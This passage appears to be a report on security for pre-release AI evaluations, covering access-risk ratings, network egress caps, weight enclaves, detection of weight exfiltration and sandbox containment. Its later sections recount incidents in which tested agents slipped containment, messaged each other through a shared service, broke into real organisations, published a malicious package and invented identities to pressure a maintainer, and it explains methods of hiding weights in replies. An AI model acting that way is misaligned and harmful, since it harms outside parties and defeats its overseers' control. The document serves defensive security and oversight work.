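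An evaluator that destroyed all its records could not defend its findings if the developer later disputed them. The contract could let it keep selected transcripts for a year to support its conclusions, provided they are encrypted and hazardous details are removed. The developer would still have to trust the evaluator to delete the rest.

### Rating the risks of each kind of access

Testers at AL2 combine several kinds of access, some of which are more dangerous than others. Hurel and colleagues at RUSI rate each kind separately in an "Access–Risk Matrix", which they developed through three workshops supported by Google. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, government staff and employees of frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The matrix covers private evaluators of closed models, but not government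 regulators.

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps but is not the main mechanism, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues did not rate.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Rebuilding from know-how | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives its purpose |
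|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Writing to model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
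| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access to the internals has more high ratings than any other kind of access, because anyone who has it can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Fine-tuning requires write access, so the three-week test falls partly into this most dangerous row. Keeping the fine-tuned copy separate protects the public model from tampering, but the copy may answer questions that the original would refuse.

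Hurel and colleagues consider queries and evaluation data the least risky kinds of access overall, although configuration is the only kind without a high rating in the table. They conclude that every kind carries some risk, since an intruder can use even a limited account to learn about a system before attacking it.

The paper's most practical conclusion is that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose amplify threats at every access level. The table supports this only in part. It has no rating for lingering permission to read a model's internals, though that would plainly help a thief. It also has no rating for stolen credentials in the row for tools and connected systems, even though that row includes API credentials and an earlier list in the paper names credential compromise as a risk there. The conclusion is still sensible, because a stolen key gives a thief whatever its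 owner could reach, but developers should not take a dash in the table to mean there is no risk.

All the ratings are expert judgements informed by research and public incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, do not publish the experts' individual scores, and want to correct the ratings with data from real evaluations. The ratings measure how much an access type contributes to a threat, not how likely the threat is or how much harm it would do, which is why accidental exposure of evaluation results gets the same rating as theft through read access to the weights. A developer can use the matrix to decide which questions to ask about a proposed test, but it would be a poor basis for dividing a security budget.

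The paper also lists technical, procedural and contractual measures against these threats, and who is responsible for them. The developer is responsible for the technical measures, which include multifactor login, hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, and environments from which nobody can export the model. Procedural measures, such as vetting, security training and session reviews, are joint responsibilities, but the developer alone approves need-to-know access and checks query patterns for signs of copying. All the contractual measures are joint, including data destruction, notice of breaches and an assessment of the evaluator's security before it gets access.

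The list makes no measure the evaluator's responsibility alone. That seems too generous to evaluators, because a developer that issues a hardware key cannot stop a tester from leaving it in an unlocked drawer. The list also has no row for tampering with the model, one of the threats for which write access is rated high. Sandboxed fine-tuning, listed under safeguard bypass, would help, but a developer working through the list threat by threat would find no tampering measures, such as checking that a model is unchanged after a test.

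### Where ordinary access control fits badly

Someone who steals a tester's account for a helpful-only model can use a dangerous model without its usual refusals. An ordinary review might class the account as low-risk because the tester can't change the system or other people's accounts. Security teams usually give the strictest protection to administrators, who can. The developer could treat access to the helpful-only version like an administrator's function, with a separate login and access only during scheduled runs. It could also set the safety filters to switch back on automatically after each batch of tests. These settings would limit a thief, but not a malicious tester. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack, and the main protection against someone with valid access is a log that another person reads.

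Evaluators also send queries in bulk, as someone copying the model through distillation would. If a test has 2,000 questions and the evaluator asks each one 25 times of both versions, because a model's answers vary, it produces 100,000 replies. AC-2(12), a control in NIST's high baseline, requires organisations to monitor accounts for unusual use, and a monitoring system set up for ordinary customers might suspend the evaluators' accounts on the first day. If the developer limits their query rate instead, they may not collect enough replies for a statistically reliable result.

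The developer can avoid this by configuring the monitor to match the test plan. The quota would be the planned 100,000 queries plus a margin, and the monitor would raise an alert if the testers asked about unrelated subjects or used a version at an unplanned time. Providing log-probabilities could reduce the number of queries, since evaluators can use them to measure performance more precisely from fewer replies. Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging, but an evaluator has to save questions and answers in order to score them. The contract should therefore allow evaluators to keep the replies but prohibit training a model on them.

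The third difficulty is that an evaluator may work for competing developers. Irregular is an evaluation partner of Anthropic, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and has also published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The separation of duties control in SP 800-53, AC-5, is meant to stop one person from abusing a system alone and does not keep two clients' secrets apart.

Law and accountancy firms have long used information barriers to stop staff who have seen one client's files from opening a rival's. An evaluator could label each project with the developer's name and have its account system enforce the same rule. This would be hard on a small organisation. If it employed two specialists in biological weapons and assigned them to rival developers, neither could check the other's work. A developer's screening of testers can also leak information, because a tester who lists recent work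 for a rival may reveal that the rival has an unreleased model in testing.

### Exposure through outsiders

Outsiders have exposed restricted models or related data in several documented cases since 2023. Most of these cases did not involve a formal pre-release evaluation, and the public accounts rarely give enough detail to identify which control failed.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 is the clearest example of failed access control. Once approved researchers had downloaded the model, no technical measure prevented them from copying it. Hurel and colleagues cite a letter from two US senators who criticised Meta for distributing the model without restricting access to it. The missing control was an environment in which researchers could use the weights but not export them. A hidden mark in each copy might have identified the source of the leak, but could not have reversed it.

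In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Surge AI, a contractor to Anthropic, had left a folder open to anyone who found it. According to Hurel and colleagues, the folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it. The case fits accidental exposure better than the category they use, access that outlives its purpose. Surge AI needed only to restrict the folder to named accounts, which is the simplest form of AC-3, and to check regularly for publicly accessible files.

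Two linked incidents in 2026 were more serious. Attackers used a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, to break into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Mercor also handled data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. Better checks on outside software might have stopped the intrusion. Developers can also limit the damage from such a breach by giving contractors less information.

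Details from that breach then helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group on the chat service Discord gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model in April. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that one member had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Its members used Mythos regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reported. They reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice.

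Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment. The reports do not explain how the login checks worked, so any diagnosis is tentative. If the contractor's account could open any model whose address its user knew, the missing control was AC-6, because permission to evaluate one model should not have extended to another. If several people shared the login, requiring a hardware key for each named user would have made sharing harder. Anthropic said its inquiry responded to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the group. In the three-week example, a tester who guessed the address of another model would be refused access, and the log would record whose account had tried it.

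## Network controls that keep weights from leaving

Hardware keys and expiry dates stop people without a valid account from querying a model. They do less against an intruder who has broken into the server that stores the weights, because the intruder can read the file without logging in to the model. Stealing the weights still requires moving a very large file out of the building, usually over a network. Egress controls limit where traffic leaving a network can go and how much can leave.

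SP 800-53 covers most of these limits in SC-7, its control on boundary protection. The base control requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at its outer boundary and at important internal ones, and to connect to outside networks only through managed devices such as firewalls. The enhancements to SC-7 add stricter rules, and an evaluator that holds a copy of an unreleased model needs several of them.

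### From separate networks to an air gap

The least restrictive measure is to put the machines that hold the weights on their own subnetwork, with a firewall between them and the staff's laptops and email. An intruder who takes over a laptop through a phishing email must then also get through the firewall. But NIST's base SC-7 control requires separate subnetworks only for components that the public can reach, such as a website. An evaluator with no public systems could keep laptops and weights on one network and still comply. SC-7(21) requires an organisation to isolate components that the organisation itself specifies, but only NIST's high baseline includes this requirement.

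A separate subnetwork may still be able to send data anywhere on the internet. Many office firewalls block unexpected incoming connections but allow almost all outgoing ones, which is convenient for staff but could also let a thief send weights out. Under SC-7(5), the network denies all traffic that the organisation has not specifically allowed. An evaluator's allow-list might contain only a server with approved software, a store for results and the developer's log server. CM-7(5) applies the same principle to programs, and NIST notes that organisations can extend it to network addresses and websites.

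The evaluator needs to choose the entries on the list carefully. If it allows all traffic to a large cloud storage service, an intruder with an account there could upload the weights to it.

If all remaining traffic passes through a single gateway, the evaluator can log every destination and count every byte in one place. SC-7(3) limits the number of outside connections, and SC-7(8) sends chosen traffic through a proxy server, which contacts the outside world on behalf of the internal machines. NIST's moderate baseline includes SC-7(3), SC-7(5) and SC-7(8), which means many organisations already have the basic equipment.

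SC-7(10) is the enhancement that deals most directly with theft. It requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) and to test its defences at an interval it chooses. NIST suggests comparing traffic with its usual volume, checking that it follows the expected format, and looking for data hidden inside other data. An evaluator could run the test by trying to send out a file of random numbers as large as the model. However, none of NIST's baselines includes SC-7(10), and a thief can get past a gateway by sending data slowly or hiding it in permitted traffic.

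An air gap removes the outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires one around the whole network. The network may join several sites, but each link between them needs at least two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. An air gap also rules out ordinary remote testing. An outside evaluator would have to work at one of the sites, or hand over the questions and wait for the developer to bring out the answers.

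| Measure | SP 800-53 entry | What it blocks | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subnetwork | SC-7, SC-7(21) | Easy movement from an infected laptop to the weights | Anything the cluster sends directly to the internet |
| Allow-list | SC-7(5) | Traffic to unknown destinations | Data sent through an approved destination |
| Single monitored gateway | SC-7(3), SC-7(8), SC-7(10) | Unlogged exits and obvious bulk transfers | Slow leaks, and data hidden in normal traffic |
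| Air gap | SC-7, as the SL5 draft applies it | All direct traffic to outside networks | Anything a person carries out |

### The weight enclave

An air gap alone could leave the weights within reach of every computer on the isolated network. The SL5 draft therefore puts them in weight enclaves, smaller isolated zones within that network. An enclave holds the weights and the systems that train, run, fine-tune or study the model directly, with as little other software as possible. Staff elsewhere on the network can send requests to the model and receive its replies. The draft uses control SC-7(21) for this and specifies what to isolate, which the control leaves open, so a company that follows the draft cannot choose to isolate something less important.

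Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network, and staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because the machines normally exchange updates constantly. Training methods that communicate less might help. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two machines and used one such method to cut the traffic between them from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. That much data fits on a portable drive, but staff would still have to carry a drive between sites for every exchange.

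Inside an enclave, only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run, and the AI chips check the signature themselves. An intruder who has taken over a server therefore can't simply start a program that copies the weights. According to the draft, an attacker might still combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. One proposed remedy is for the chips to accept only approved sequences.

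The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher may not type a command, look at the result and then type the next one.

The final barrier is a hardware cap on how many bytes can leave per second. It limits the loss even if nobody notices the attack and the code-signing process fails. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if, for example, only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

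### What a cap lets through

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a figure for the cap, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. For illustration, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. Copying it out would take about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes per second (kB/s), by which time the model would probably be out of date.

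During a three-week test, a cap of 1 MB/s would let a thief take the whole model with more than a week to spare. A cap of 10 kB/s would limit the theft to about 18 GB, less than 2 per cent of the model.

Text is much smaller than model weights. At about four bytes per token, a 10 kB/s connection can carry 2,500 tokens per second, far more than a person can read. The table compares the size of the weights with that of the data evaluators might want to take out.

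| Data leaving the enclave | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 replies of 500 tokens | 200 MB | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Log-probabilities of 100,000 possible next tokens, at one position | 200 kB | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| All activations for one token | 3.3 MB | 3.3 seconds | 328 seconds |
| All activations for a 1,000-token conversation | 3.3 GB | 55 minutes | 3.8 days |
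| A simple probe trained on one layer | 33 kB | 0.03 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| One gradient for every weight, at two bytes each | 2 TB | 23 days | 6.3 years |

The activation figures are based on an assumed model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. The total is about 3.3 MB per token.

A cap of 10 kB/s would be far too low for a popular commercial service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy group of 72 AI chips sends roughly 1.4 MB of text per second, even at two bytes per token. At that rate, 1 TB of data could leave in a little over eight days. A developer that serves customers and evaluators from the same enclave would have to set the cap high enough for customer traffic. It could better protect an unreleased model by running it for evaluators in a separate enclave with a much lower cap.

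### Testing within these limits

Black-box testing fits easily under the cap. The 100,000 replies from the three-week test in the previous section would take less than six hours to send at 10 kB/s if they averaged 500 tokens. Most AL2 work fits too. The outbound cap does not apply to the fine-tuning examples an evaluator sends into the enclave, and an evaluator rarely needs log-probabilities for more than the few most likely tokens.

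To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest in their draft that the model's written reasoning be removed from its replies before they leave the enclave. This would hurt evaluation, because evaluators who look for deception often need that reasoning. Even AL1 includes it. At 10 kB/s, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take four seconds to leave, so the cap is a poor reason to withhold the reasoning from a small team of testers.

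White-box research is different because its raw data is so large. Exporting every activation from one 1,000-token conversation would take almost four days, and a study might need thousands of conversations. The analysis therefore has to run inside the enclave, which is where the draft puts it. The results can still be small enough to export quickly. For example, a probe that detects signs of deliberate underperformance might need only one number for each of the 16,384 activations in a layer, and could be exported in a few seconds.

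But the ban on interactive coding conflicts with how researchers usually do this work. They look at activations, notice something odd, change a line of code and try again, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. Under the draft, each new version of the program would need testing and a signature before it could run. If approval took one working day, a team with 15 working days could try at most 15 versions one after another. The developer's reviewers would also learn how the evaluator's test works.

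The ban makes sense because someone who can run arbitrary code next to the weights can use it to compress them, hide them in results or look for a way around the cap. The draft lets researchers run unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments with few privileges and no direct access to the weights.

As a compromise, evaluators could develop the method outside the enclave on a less sensitive model, then submit the finished program for approval. The developer could also provide a signed toolkit that lets evaluators choose a layer, a set of prompts and a type of probe without writing new code. This would work well for planned measurements but less well for exploration, because the developer can't anticipate everything evaluators will want to try. The more flexible the toolkit became, the more it would resemble the interactive environment that the draft bans. Thiergart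 and colleagues list as an open question whether their proposed safeguards for signed code are feasible for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

### Where the cap stops helping

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls where this is not true. The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters at one byte each take up only 10 GB and could leave in 11.6 days at 10 kB/s. The cap also suits video models poorly, because their legitimate outputs are so large. Half an hour of video at 5 megabits per second is about 1.1 GB, which would take 31 hours to send at the same rate.

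Compression can also make weights faster to steal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model's weights about sixteenfold with little loss of measured ability, and they estimate that compression could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. If the same ratio held for the trillion-parameter model, measured from the usual two bytes per parameter, the compressed weights would take up about 125 GB. Moving them at 10 kB/s would take less than five months instead of 3.2 years. The ratio may not carry over to a frontier model, but a careful developer would still base the cap on the compressed size.

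Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed chatbot text to about a tenth the size of its raw tokens. With text that compact, the developer could lower the cap from 10 kB/s to 1 kB/s and still send 2,500 tokens per second, while the uncompressed weights would take almost 32 years to send. But to decode the text, the sender and receiver must run the same model and get exactly the same results, and small numerical differences between machines can make decoding fail.

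The cap must also apply to the enclave as a whole. If 100 servers each had their own exit and their own limit of 10 kB/s, a thief who controlled all of them could take 1 MB/s. The draft also allows staff to carry larger transfers by hand on drives, which bypass the cap. Two-person approval under AC-3(2) matters most for those transfers. If a developer sends an evaluator a copy of the weights, the developer's cap no longer protects that copy, so the evaluator needs its own cap.

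A rival could also copy a model without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). At 2,500 tokens per second, an enclave could release 216 million tokens a day for this purpose. Brown and colleagues note that copies made this way typically perform significantly worse than the original, so distillation is not equivalent to stealing the weights. But the cap does little to prevent distillation, so the developer still needs the query quotas and logs from the three-week test.

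### What developers use and researchers have measured

In a May 2025 post on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said that it had deployed egress limits, which restrict the rate of outbound traffic. It said its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that somebody is stealing weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

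Anthropic's measure depends partly on detection, unlike the hardware cap in the SL5 draft. The company's ASL-3 report lists egress limits alongside two-person authorisation and control over the software on staff devices. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* understandably leaves out some details so that attackers don't learn too much about current protections, but an outsider who doesn't know the limit or the model's size cannot work out how long a theft would take.

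An intruder who controls the server could hide weights in ordinary replies by slightly changing the model's choice of words, and an accomplice could then decode the weights from the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the same prompts again on a separate, trusted server, and measures how well a developer can spot the hidden weights. Models choose words partly at random, but the second server can reuse the random numbers from the first. The two replies should therefore be nearly identical, and differences may reveal hidden data.

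On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an undetected attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a 1 TB model on a server that sends out about 1,000 GB a day, the estimated time for a theft rose from about one day to more than 200. If a developer also capped outgoing traffic at 1 MB/s and the thief could use only 0.5 per cent of it, the theft would take more than six years instead of 11.6 days. These estimates depend on replies being the only way out and on the trusted server being secure.

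The check is harder to use because tiny rounding errors can lead two uncompromised servers to choose different words. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one such mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of normal replies, depending on the model. They therefore built a monitor that combines evidence from many replies. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, provided normal traffic remains similar to the traffic used to set it up.

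The monitor caught every simulated attack on four open models when the attacker did not know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew them could be much harder to detect. On two of the models, the monitor still missed all or nearly all of these attacks after 250 replies, even at the highest leak rates tested. One undetected attack leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate and 2,500 tokens per second, a thief would need more than 3,000 years to take 1 TB, but could take a 256-bit encryption key in under four seconds. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only the key.

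Evaluation traffic could also make the monitor less accurate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that it may need recalibration when the prompts change or when somebody chooses new prompts in response to earlier answers, and evaluators routinely do both. A developer that calibrated the monitor on ordinary customer conversations could get false alarms during a test of biology or hacking skills, so it should first collect normal replies to similar prompts on a trusted server.

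In their work on compression, Rinberg and colleagues describe a much stricter arrangement. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and improves it by asking a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits need to leave the protected system. On easier benchmarks, this corrected between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and a larger Claude model had got right. Some of the gain came from Haiku's extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19 per cent when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent with Opus's help. The arrangement might suit some customers, but evaluators need an unreleased model's own replies to find out what it can do, and this method would mostly test the smaller model.

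## Keeping the tested model inside the evaluation

Capping outgoing data at 10 kB/s would delay the theft of a large model's weights by years, but it would barely slow an attack on another company, because a request that tries a weak password on a login page is only a few kilobytes. Anyone who tests a model's hacking skills therefore needs containment, the measures that keep the model from acting on systems outside the test.

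The tested model starts inside the platform, whereas a thief who wants its weights has to get in first. The model works as an agent, carrying out many steps on its own and using tools such as a command line. In a capture-the-flag test, a common format for measuring hacking skills, its goal is to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked real organisations during tests of hacking skills.

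### Building a closed test environment

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released free sandboxing tools for Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox. The model replies with a command, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox to run, and the result goes back to the model. The model can stay on the developer's servers, and the key to its API never has to enter the sandbox, where the model's commands could read it.

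AISI's guidance grades three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the computer running the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems it can contact, including the internet. An evaluator can set each one separately. For example, a model that answers chemistry questions may need no tools, while one that attacks a simulated company needs many tools and a small network.

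The toolkit offers different levels of host isolation. Containers start quickly but share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and shares less with its host. AISI provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a small company's network. It invents a company and builds five simulated machines. Each run starts on a fresh virtual machine, which the evaluator destroys afterwards so that nothing carries over to the next run. The machine holds no password or key that works anywhere else, and a firewall blocks all traffic out of the simulated network. The invented company's web address ends in .test, which the internet's naming rules reserve for testing, so no real company can own it. The model may infer from the ending that the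 company is fictional, so an evaluator that wants more realism could register an ordinary address instead.

A separate system outside the sandbox records every command and connection, and the model cannot edit the record. Someone on duty has the authority to stop the run. That person first cuts the network connection, then freezes the machine so investigators can examine it, then calls the model's developer.

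Inspect supports much of this. According to *Sandboxing*, AISI's documentation for the software, an evaluator can give each test item its own files and create simulated machines for a hacking test. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's CAISI adopt the sandbox tools. AISI reports that Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect.

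The guidance is not a standard, and nobody certifies that an evaluator has followed it. It leaves the level of isolation to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each evaluation. AISI also warned in 2025 that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect itself.

### A shared service at OpenAI

The most extensive incident happened in OpenAI's own tests, without an outside evaluator. The company was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

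The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service on OpenAI's network that supplied software packages. That service had its own internet connection and many runs shared it, so it was the boundary between the sandboxes and the internet, and between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. But from 12 May, agents in training runs used it to leave each other messages, and from 26 May they used it to reach the internet.

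An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when OpenAI's security team responded to an incident on the same service on 5 July, its leaders did not know about the messages between agents. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July agents had internet access again, and over the following days they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July, a day after a security alert about activity on its network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals.

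The choice of tasks contributed to agents going outside the evaluation. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and when they could not solve a task as intended, some looked for the answer on other companies' systems.

OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers get. In a later test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Evaluators often remove such protections on purpose, so the version of a model they test can be much harder to contain than the one the public uses.

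OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these tests either. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is favourable because it is based on the monitoring system OpenAI had in late August, after studying the incident.

OpenAI asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research for an independent analysis, which runs to 91 pages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the signals from May and the six days after 13 July in which agents moved through OpenAI's own network.

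OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes plans for stricter network limits across the company's research systems and regular automated attacks on its own defences. In another August post, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work did not yet meet the stricter controls.

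### One environment, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, the first in April. All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, the outside evaluator that also works for OpenAI.

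Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, the model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

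The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that it had broken into a real system. Anthropic hopes that this reflects progress but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. Even the newest model stopped only after the break-in, so an evaluator cannot rely on a model's judgement to keep it inside a test.

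Six runs among 141,006 are also hard to find by spot checks. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one in a hundred a 6 per cent chance.

Other developers had used the same environment. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test and broken into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name (OpenAI, 2026). According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta later disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. All three developers blamed a misconfigured Irregular test. The Record, a cybersecurity news site,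 noted that Irregular had not disclosed the total number of incidents.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, which Irregular had corrected before the first disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, unless Irregular is counting the underlying environment rather than the stories built on it. Either way, one evaluator's mistake affected tests for at least three rival developers. The developers could have discovered the mistake before the first run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

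Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began a white paper on containment. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its review.

### Internet access by choice

AISI, which wrote the sandboxing guidance, had its own incident within days. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

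In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. AISI acknowledges that in several cases an agent failed only because a person was alert.

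Agents also found things that other agents had left on the public internet. One agent left instructions and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. Destroying each virtual machine after its run does not prevent this reuse if agents can store things elsewhere.

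AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but by then the agent had been active for up to three days. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network, and AISI had no monitor specifically for the evaluation. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, less capable models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision soon enough.

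Some instructions were also wrong, which in a number of runs made the agent believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. As with OpenAI's unsolved tasks, this may have led it to try other routes, though AISI notes that agents sometimes went outside the scope even when they had what they needed.

AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access. It is adding live monitoring and the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations, and it will check that every challenge can be solved in the intended way.

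Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these failures had different causes but one thing in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." That slightly overstates the similarity, since AISI's general monitoring did catch its agents. But in every case with a published timeline, nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop an agent at its first step outside the evaluation.

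### What developers now ask of testers

In a post on 4 August, OpenAI announced a review but set no rules. It promised to examine how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and to set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. In a later post on Astra, it promised to recommend security controls for outside testers.

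Anthropic published specific practices on 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the practices, and says it follows them itself.

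By default, the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

Before the real runs begin, the evaluator should also have the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. This trial should take place under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. A model with strong hacking skills is well suited to this task, but if it finds no way out in a short trial, it may still find one during an evaluation, which may involve thousands of runs.

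Every prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access may be false. In Irregular's environment, that claim was false and made real systems look like part of the exercise. Even clear instructions are a weak defence on their own. AISI's prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet.

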